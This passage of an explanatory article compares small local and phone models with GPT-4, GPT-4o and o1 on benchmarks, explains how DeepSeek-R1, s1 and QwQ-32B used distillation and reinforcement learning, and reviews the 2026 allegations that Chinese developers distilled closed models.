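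Gemma 4 E4B did much better on GPQA Diamond, where it beat GPT-4o by nine points. The 23-month lag is too long for this test, though, because another phone-sized model beat GPT-4o earlier. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61% in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. That was 15 months after GPT-4o and nearly 29 after the original GPT-4. Hunyuan-4B scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, 22 points below GPT-4o, so either it was strong only in a narrow area or Tencent tuned it for questions like GPQA's.

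On MMLU-Pro, E4B scored five points below GPT-4o. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives LMArena ratings for the two largest Gemma 4 models, but Google published none for the phone versions, so there is no public evidence that people find E4B's answers as good as GPT-4o's.

The Intelligence Index can't settle the matter. Its scores for the two OpenAI models, in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4* and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (May '24)*, are estimates. The phone model's score of 5, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 E4B*, may also come from a slightly different version of the index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) gave the same model 19 on an older, easier version. By late 2026 the index's tasks were so hard that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, released 14 months apart, had the same score, and a two-point gap at that end of the scale means very little.

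E4B is clearly weaker at longer jobs. Google DeepMind's card compares it with Gemma 4 31B, which needs a gaming card or a good laptop:

- On recent competition programming problems, E4B solved 52% and the 31B model 80%.
- On simulated customer-service jobs, where the model has to hold a conversation and use software tools, E4B completed 42% and the 31B model 77%.
- On finding particular passages in a text of 128,000 tokens, E4B scored 25% and the 31B model 66%.

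The model card gives no GPT-4o scores for these tests, so they don't show which of the two models is better. They do show that E4B fails most of the tasks that people would now want an assistant to do unsupervised. E4B accepts more kinds of input, and longer input, than the original GPT-4, which took only text, up to about 8,000 tokens. E4B also takes images, video and speech, and up to 128,000 tokens.

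The claim that E4B matches GPT-4o is plausible for short questions in maths, science and programming, probably false for general knowledge, and untested for ordinary conversation.

### Speed, memory and battery on a phone

Google published speeds for both of its AI models for phones, E4B and the smaller E2B, on two expensive phones. The figures below, from Google's *Gemma 4*, are for each phone's graphics chip, which is faster than its main processor.

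| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 2.58 GB | 3.65 GB |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | 52 tokens a second | 22 tokens a second |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 56 tokens a second | 25 tokens a second |
| Wait for the first token | 0.3 seconds | 0.8 to 0.9 seconds |

Two years earlier, Phi-3-mini ran at 12 tokens a second on an iPhone 14. E4B's 25 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro is faster than most people read, but E4B got its test scores in a mode where it reasons at length before it answers, so the user has to wait. GPT-4o answers at once. At 25 tokens a second, the wait would be 80 seconds for 2,000 tokens of reasoning and more than 13 minutes for 20,000.

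E4B needs up to about 3.4 GB of working memory on these phones, depending on which chip runs it. It fits easily on a 12 GB phone and can fit on an 8 GB one, but not on an entry-level phone with 4 GB. E2B might just fit on the 4 GB phone, and it scores 43% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 36% for the original GPT-4. E4B's 3.65 GB file uses less than 4 bits for each of its 8 billion parameters, so the copy on the phone is probably a little worse than the one Google DeepMind tested.

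Google's speed table doesn't cover battery use or heat. A phone has no fan, so its chip slows down when it gets hot, and several minutes of continuous reasoning will heat it more than a short reply. If a phone draws 5 watts while generating text, a typical battery of about 16 watt-hours would last a little over three hours, and an 80-second answer would use less than 1% of the charge. These are round numbers rather than measurements, but they suggest that heat and waiting time limit occasional use of a phone model more than the battery does.

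Anyone can try E4B on an iPhone through a free Google app, but most people will only ever use the model that comes with the phone. In 2025 Apple said the model in its iPhones had about 3 billion parameters, compressed to roughly 2 bits each. Google based Gemini Nano 4, the next version of Android's built-in model, on Gemma 4 and planned to have it on phones before the end of 2026. Built-in models handle jobs such as summarizing messages and suggesting replies, while Apple and Google send harder requests to their data centres. So even if a phone can run a model that beats GPT-4 on some tests, its owner may not use that model for the questions they would have asked GPT-4.

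### Why the answer changes with the test and the device

A model can match GPT-4 on one test and fall well short of it on another. OpenAI's table includes Meta's reported scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a July 2024 model that needs about 4.3 GB at 4 bits and runs on an ordinary 8 GB laptop. It scored 72.6% on HumanEval, above the original GPT-4's 67%. By that test, GPT-4's level reached cheap laptops in 16 months. But the model scored 30% on GPQA, against GPT-4's 36%, and 68% on MMLU, against 86%. On those two tests, it was not far ahead of the small models that people were comparing with ChatGPT a few months earlier.

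This is partly because some skills take much less memory than others. Google DeepMind's model card shows this well, because one developer ran all the tests. It compares Gemma 4 E4B with Gemma 3 27B, a model from a year earlier that is several times larger and does not reason before answering.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 20.8% | 42.5% | 21.7 |
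| Recent programming problems | 29.1% | 52.0% | 22.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 58.6% | 16.2 |
| MMLU in several languages | 70.7% | 76.6% | 5.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6% | 69.4% | 1.8 |

The phone model gained most where writing out intermediate steps helps, and least where the model mainly has to know the answer. A reasoning model can make up for its small size by spending more time on a problem, but extra time doesn't help it recall a fact it never stored. This probably helps explain why the lag on GPQA Diamond varies so much over time. In the first half of 2024, the best small models scored 30 to 36%, about the same as GPT-4 and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores then rose quickly, and by August 2025 even a model with 4.2 billion parameters scored above 60%.

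Blind votes give a different answer again, because most questions people ask a chatbot are easier than exam questions. Gemma 3n scored 65% on MMLU, 21 points below GPT-4, but could still rank above it because voters seldom asked anything that depended on that difference. For someone who mostly wants help with emails, the vote is the better guide to when their phone caught up with GPT-4. MMLU matters more for someone who looks up medical or legal facts, and phone models hadn't caught up on it by mid-2025. Gemma 4 E4B's 76.6% on the multilingual version suggests that the gap has narrowed since, although the two tests aren't the same and its English score would probably be higher.

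The devices differ mainly in how large a model they can hold. A 24 GB card holds about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits, a 64 GB laptop about 70 billion and a phone about 4 billion. Developers took 12 months to get from Gemma 2 27B on the card to Gemma 3n on the phone, which has a similar rating and uses about a fifth of the memory. The laptop's extra memory let it run a better model than the card, but not match GPT-4 much earlier. At the end of 2024, the laptop could run a model close to the GPT-4 models then on sale, at 8.7 tokens a second, while the card ran a weaker model several times faster.

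The length of the lag also depends on the starting point. Tunguz wrote that a laptop can run a model with similar performance within three to four months of a frontier release, while Willison's post implies 21 months. These claims are closer than they look because Willison counted from GPT-4's first release to a model that equalled its successors. The lag is shorter when counted from a successor, as Qwen2.5-72B was five months behind GPT-4 Turbo on LiveBench. The frontier had also advanced by the time Llama 3.3 ran on Willison's laptop, when OpenAI was already selling o1, which scored 75% on GPQA Diamond.

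## OpenAI's o1 and the small reasoning models taught by DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model. In its intermediate steps it tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits this to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems repeatedly and training made the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME 2024, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 9%.

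OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 5 December. A little over four months after o1-mini's release, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched it on GPQA Diamond. That model was trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight reasoning model. Small models took seven to eight months to match o1, and even then they still trailed it on some tests.

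### Four months for o1-mini, about eight for o1

The scores below come from Epoch AI's data. The Intelligence Index scores are from a mid-2025 version of the index, so they can't be compared with the 2026 scores given earlier.

| Model | Available from | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | not public | 60% (62% at high effort) | 74% | 43 | 1,335 |
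| o1 | 5 December 2024 | not public | 75% | 84% | 52 | 1,398 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22 January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% | 41 | |
| QwQ-32B | 6 March 2025 | 33 billion | 59% | 76% | 48 | 1,336 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 28 May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% | 42 | |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 15 July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | 82% | 51 | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 29 July 2025 | 31 billion | 71% | 81% | 53 | 1,382 |

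DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B equalled o1-mini on both exams but was two points behind on the Intelligence Index. Just under six months after o1-mini's release, Alibaba's QwQ-32B passed it on the index and beat it by one point in LMArena's blind votes. The first model that could run on an ordinary 8 GB laptop and come within a point or so of o1-mini on all three tests appeared in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-mini's release.

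o1-mini was an easier target than o1. OpenAI (2024) designed it for maths, coding and science, and rated its knowledge of other subjects as no better than that of small models such as GPT-4o mini. o1-preview, released the same day, scored 73% on GPQA Diamond, so o1-mini never led on that test. The four months are the lag to a score of 62%, which both models reached that day.

o1-preview also affects the lag for o1. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, came within a point of o1 on GPQA Diamond, or about two questions out of 198, seven months after o1's release. But o1-preview had reached 73% in September 2024, so the lag to that score was ten months. OpenAI's own test gave o1 77%, which would make EXAONE's gap three points instead of one.

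Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, also from Alibaba, passed o1 on the Intelligence Index by 53 to 52, nearly eight months after o1's release. It was still four points behind on GPQA Diamond and three on MMLU-Pro, and its LMArena rating implies that it would win about 48% of votes against o1. In Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2025, no model that fits on a gaming card had reached o1's 75% on GPQA Diamond.

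Small models reached similar scores sooner in maths. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50% on AIME 2024 in November 2024, eleven weeks after o1-preview scored 45%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model scored 73% less than seven weeks after o1's release in December. OpenAI had published a score of 74% for o1 in September, and the December version scored 79%. The exam has 30 problems, so the student was about half a problem behind the September result and two problems behind the December one.

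Models of 31 to 33 billion parameters fit comfortably on a 32 GB card at 4 bits, but a 24 GB card is a tight fit. Willison (2025) noted compressed copies of QwQ-32B ranging from 17.2 to 34.8 GB. The model card copied in DeepInfra's *QwQ 32B* lists 64 layers and 8 key-value heads. With 128 numbers per head, 20,000 tokens of reasoning need a 5.2 GB cache, which leaves just enough room for the smallest copy on a 24 GB card. Running that copy, an RTX 4090 could write at most 59 tokens a second. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems, so a small model that wrote as much at that speed would need at least two and a half minutes per problem.

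### How distillation works

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the classic form for models that sort things into categories. Such a model gives every category a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all categories

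T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose a teacher is given a photograph of a BMW and scores "BMW" at 10, "garbage truck" at 5 and "carrot" at 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5, they are 65%, 24% and 11%. The probabilities of the wrong answers show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which is information that the ordinary label "BMW" leaves out. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities are too small to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models.

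The student then learns from the label and the teacher together:

loss = α × CE(correct label, student) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(teacher at T, student at T)

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct category. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all categories of p × log(p ÷ q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. It is zero when p and q are the same for every category. The weight α sets the balance between CE and KL, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small α. A high temperature weakens the training signal from the teacher, and the factor T² makes up for that. *KDExplainer* (2021) gives the same loss without this factor.

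Hinton and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

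A language model is also a classifier, with every possible next token as a category. Classic distillation would therefore need the teacher's probabilities for more than a hundred thousand tokens at every position in the text, and both models would have to divide text into the same tokens. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models don't. The simpler form, which DeepSeek used, needs only text that the teacher has written. The student trains to predict that text one token at a time:

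loss = −(1 ÷ N) × sum over n of log q(token n, given the question and all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the teacher's text and q is again the student's probability. At each position, the student gets only the token the teacher picked, not the probabilities of the alternatives. The teacher picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so over enough text this loss teaches much the same thing as the classic one at a temperature of 1. Training on written text also lets a developer check the teacher's answers and discard the attempts that got them wrong.

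The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT were trained with this same loss and gained little ability from it. Their training text was mostly finished answers, while the 2025 student models also learned from the reasoning that led to the answers.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

OpenAI did not let outsiders read o1's reasoning. It showed users a model-written summary instead, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. DeepSeek released R1 with its weights in January 2025, so anyone with enough hardware could run it and read its full reasoning. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take about 360 GB at 4-bit precision, far more than any gaming card, laptop or phone can hold in memory.

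Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company trained it. They began with R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them against the known solution. The training then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

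If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its AIME score rose from 16% to 78% and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek trained the final R1 further to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on general tasks. R1 scored 80% on AIME, about the same as o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, about four points below o1.

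DeepSeek made R1's students in four steps:

1. It collected problems whose answers it could check. These were mostly in maths and programming.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem. DeepSeek kept the correct ones and removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read.
3. It added about 178,000 examples of general tasks, such as writing and translation, partly from the training data of an earlier model.
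4. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by going through the combined set two or three times.

The set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is nearly 30 times as many tokens as in the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used to train models to imitate ChatGPT.

| Student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
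|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29% | 34% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 59% | 53% |
| 32 billion | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| 70 billion | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| *GPT-4o, for comparison* | 9% | 50% | 33% |
| *o1-mini, for comparison* | 64% | 60% | 54% |

LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent competition programming problems. The smallest student takes up less than 1 GB when stored at 4 bits per weight. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did far worse on the science questions. The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on all three tests. OpenAI reported a higher AIME score for o1-mini, 70%, but that is still below the student's.

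DeepSeek ran these tests itself. Epoch AI also lists 62% on GPQA Diamond for the 32-billion-parameter student, but it lists only 48% for the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with the 59% DeepSeek reported. The smaller student fits easily on a 24 GB card. By DeepSeek's figure, it came within a point of o1-mini four months after o1-mini's release, but by Epoch AI's figure it was far behind.

### One base model trained two ways

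Guo and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek's student models could have learned to reason just as well without a teacher. They took Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student, and trained it on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, using the reinforcement learning method that had produced R1-Zero. At 512 answers a step, the model generated over five million answers during training.

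The table shows the result beside that of the student trained on R1's reasoning. The first row, for Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the same model, comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
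| Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| *R1 itself, for comparison* | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Both methods improved on the chat version, and fine-tuning on R1's text did so by much more. It beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming, but by only 7 on GPQA Diamond, which also tests scientific knowledge. All the trained models scored near the top of the scale on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems.

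Reinforcement learning did even worse with smaller models. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. This may be partly because, under the advantage formula, a weak model that gets all 16 answers wrong earns the same reward for each, so training favours none of them. A teacher's text supplies correct solutions to problems the student could not solve by itself. Reinforcement learning did help a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized in maths. After the training, it scored 22% on AIME 2024, against 8% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, built on a newer maths model, scored 56%.

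The comparison has some weaknesses. DeepSeek tried only one recipe for reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. It also did not give the two methods equal amounts of computing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a review from August 2026, still cites DeepSeek's own account of the result. On the other hand, DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, and expected that adding some could improve them substantially.

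Training a reasoning model costs much less for anyone who can use an existing teacher model. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, not counting the base model. Producing the training text accounted for $10,000 of that.

### s1 and its thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues, from Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere, wanted to know how little teaching text was enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed any question that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could already answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning. Fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on them took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, or about seven chip-hours.

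The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on AIME, 92.6% on MATH-500 and 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. These scores are slightly better than DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning with five million attempts, although s1 started from the chat version and DeepSeek from the untuned base. Muennighoff and colleagues then added a technique they call budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the stop and added the word "Wait". The model often then went back and corrected a mistake, which raised AIME to 56.7% and GPQA Diamond to 59.6%. The gains flattened out after about six extensions, and blocking the stop too often could send the model into loops.

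Two other results suggest that s1 learned a way of working rather than new maths. The researchers' automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, and training on all 59,000 examples gave little further improvement. But the choice of examples did matter, since picking 1,000 at random or taking the 1,000 longest lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average.

Working step by step and checking the work is a style, like the one the 2023 imitations copied from ChatGPT, but this one helps a model get more problems right. The model can still only use knowledge and skills it already has, and Qwen2.5-32B was much stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023.

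### QwQ-32B and the case for reinforcement learning

Six weeks after DeepSeek released its distilled models, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, built on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base as one of those models. Alibaba (2025) credits QwQ-32B's performance to reinforcement learning and compares it with the full DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained QwQ-32B in two stages. In the first, the model practised maths and programming, while one program checked its final answers to maths problems and another ran its code against test cases. In the second, it trained on general abilities, such as following instructions, with rewards from a separate model and from fixed rules. This resembles the approach that DeepSeek had found inferior to distillation at this size. Yet QwQ-32B scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, well above the 41 scored by R1's student. On GPQA Diamond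 it scored 59%, compared with 55% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model and 62% for R1's student.

QwQ-32B is weaker evidence than it appears that a small model can learn to reason without a teacher. The Qwen team started reinforcement learning from a "cold-start checkpoint", and DeepInfra's copy of the model card lists supervised fine-tuning among the training stages. In DeepSeek's account of R1, cold-start data means a few thousand worked examples of reasoning, which models helped to write. s1 shows how much a thousand such examples can improve the same base model. *Compact Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba has not disclosed the training data for QwQ-32B, so outsiders can't tell what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

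Reinforcement learning may also depend heavily on what the base model can already do. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes experiments in which Qwen2.5 models improved at maths even when the rewards were unrelated to whether their answers were right. The models already solved some problems by writing code, and the training seems largely to have made them do so more often. If the same is true of QwQ-32B, Alibaba's pretraining explains part of its performance, as it does for the models distilled from R1 and Gemini.

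### How much a strong teacher matters

Developers trained several 32-billion-parameter models from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, using different teachers. The scores below are from Muennighoff and colleagues, who took some of them from the developers' reports. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are open models from two other groups.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Teacher's AIME score | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
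| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50% | 43% |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60% | 50%, or 57% with budget forcing |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 80% | 63% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 80% | 73% |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B had the stronger teacher and scored 20 points higher. More text from the same teacher also helped. Of the two students of R1, the one trained on 47 times as many examples scored only 10 points higher. Every student scored below its teacher. The sample is small and the groups chose their questions differently, but the results suggest that a better teacher helps more than a larger amount of text.

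The date when a small model catches up therefore depends most on when a strong teacher becomes available. DeepSeek released its students together with R1, so almost all of the four months between o1-mini and its match went into building an open model that could reason well enough to teach them, and very little into fine-tuning. The next size down took longer. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. Its successor in May scored 61%, but it had both an updated R1 as its teacher and a newer Qwen model as its base, so the scores don't show which change contributed more.

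Without a teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model might have reached o1-mini's level only slightly later. QwQ-32B reached it on the Intelligence Index within six weeks of R1's students, though perhaps with some help from a teacher too. The teacher probably matters much more for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, since DeepSeek gained little from reinforcement learning at that size unless the model already specialized in maths. Guo and colleagues also expected that going beyond human ability would take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on a capability only after a developer has built a model that has it.

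As with the phone models, longer reasoning can't make up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including small models taught by R1, at different lengths of reasoning. To make the R1-taught models reason longer, the researchers added "Wait" up to 12 times, as in s1. The paper found that longer reasoning was not an effective way to improve answers to questions that depend on knowledge. That helps explain why small models caught up with o1-mini, which itself had little general knowledge, much sooner than they caught up with o1.

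## Training on the outputs of closed models

DeepSeek trained its small models on the outputs of R1, whose weights and reasoning were public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed and send customers only the answers, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. All three forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs, and say that others have done it.

If training on the outputs of closed models explains most of the catch-up, a company could lengthen the lag by guarding its models better or releasing them later. The best public estimate is that such training cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which would explain a large part of the catch-up but probably not all of it.

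### The allegations and the replies

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models to train R1's successor, according to Taipei Times (2026). The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said it had noticed the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It blamed such attempts on companies and researchers around the world but named none.

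Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

The table's last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the same rough figure, which comes from Nathan Lambert, author of the newsletter Interconnects. For comparison, R1's students learned from about 4.3 billion tokens.

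| Developer | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,510 billion |
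| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 billion |

The token figures probably overstate the amount of training text, because Anthropic says several of these developers also used Claude to grade answers, clean data or write software. The counts also changed quickly. Anthropic's first figure for Alibaba, which Ofonagoro (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, was less than a fifth of its September figure.

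Anthropic says Alibaba collected written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This accusation matters most for home computers because one of those families includes the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Anthropic did not say which model sizes benefited.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within days, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI did not accuse Moonshot until 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption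 bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the distillation to Moonshot.

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded. Alibaba did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

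China's Ministry of Commerce replied instead. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes the ministry's first statement as a flat denial and an argument that distillation is common in both countries. On 8 September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

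Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, which rest on its own records of requests and payments. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it competes with these developers and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. But the practice itself is hard to doubt. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the evidence of distillation strong, though she warned senators against explaining Chinese progress by theft alone. It is much less clear how much the developers gained from distillation.

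Anthropic also claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, tests of those models through the developers' own services may have partly measured Claude. Tests of the downloaded weights don't have this problem.

### What a closed model withholds

A closed model normally returns only text, without the probabilities behind it. Suppose the teacher model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A student model trained on those probabilities learns all three from one example. With only the text, the student sees the third token about once in 20 similar cases, and needs many more cases to estimate how likely it is.

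Training on more text makes up for not having a closed model's probabilities. A footnote in Epoch AI's piece says that R1's students learned from its probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training them on R1's text. The students' results therefore show how much a model can learn without the probabilities.

Losing the full reasoning is a bigger handicap. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic says that Claude now summarizes its own, which makes collected transcripts less useful for training. In a full chain of reasoning, each step follows closely from the last, so a small model can learn to produce it. A summary skips steps, so a small model trained on it has to learn to produce conclusions that it can't work out. Summaries also leave out most false starts and corrections. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT had the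 same handicap because they learned mostly from finished answers.

A closed model that hides its reasoning can still be used to train other models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning without seeing Claude's reasoning. A closed model can also write large numbers of practice problems. When it works as a coding agent, the customer can see its commands and finished code. The campaigns Anthropic described in February concentrated on coding and using software tools, where the visible output contains much of what a student model needs.

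### How much it saves

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho asks whether training on a stronger model's outputs could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Many Chinese and open-weight developers face roughly that shortage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Ho started with R1's students. To reach their scores without a teacher, a model would need several times as much pretraining compute for GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more for a set of maths problems. Ho distrusted gains that varied so much between tests, and looked for evidence about broader ability:

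- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so distillation accounts for a sixfold saving at most.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, judging by their speed. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, a gap of roughly 42 rating points. On some other tests, especially of factual knowledge, the mini models do much worse.

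One of these savings is in training data and the other is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Ho's "weak guess" was that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Because savings multiply, the share of the gap they cover is best measured on a logarithmic scale, where a threefold saving would cover about half of a tenfold gap and a fivefold saving about 70%. There is no better public figure for distillation's share. Anthropic wrote in February that its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no number. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the later disclosures don't measure the effect either.

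The number of teacher outputs seems to matter less than the table above might suggest. R1's two 32-billion-parameter students differ by only about 2 points on AIME for each doubling of the examples, and s1 gained little from examples beyond its first thousand. These were narrow tests of maths, and agents that work for hours may need far more examples. But if the pattern holds more widely, a closed company that blocked half of a rival's requests would barely slow the rival down.

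The student's size limits the gain more. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its 32-billion-parameter student does nearly as much calculation per token as its teacher. The smaller students lost much more performance. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. By total parameters, the largest models that fit on a 24 GB card are about a hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.

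### Other explanations for the catch-up

Toner testified that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow American ones so quickly. There are four other possible reasons.

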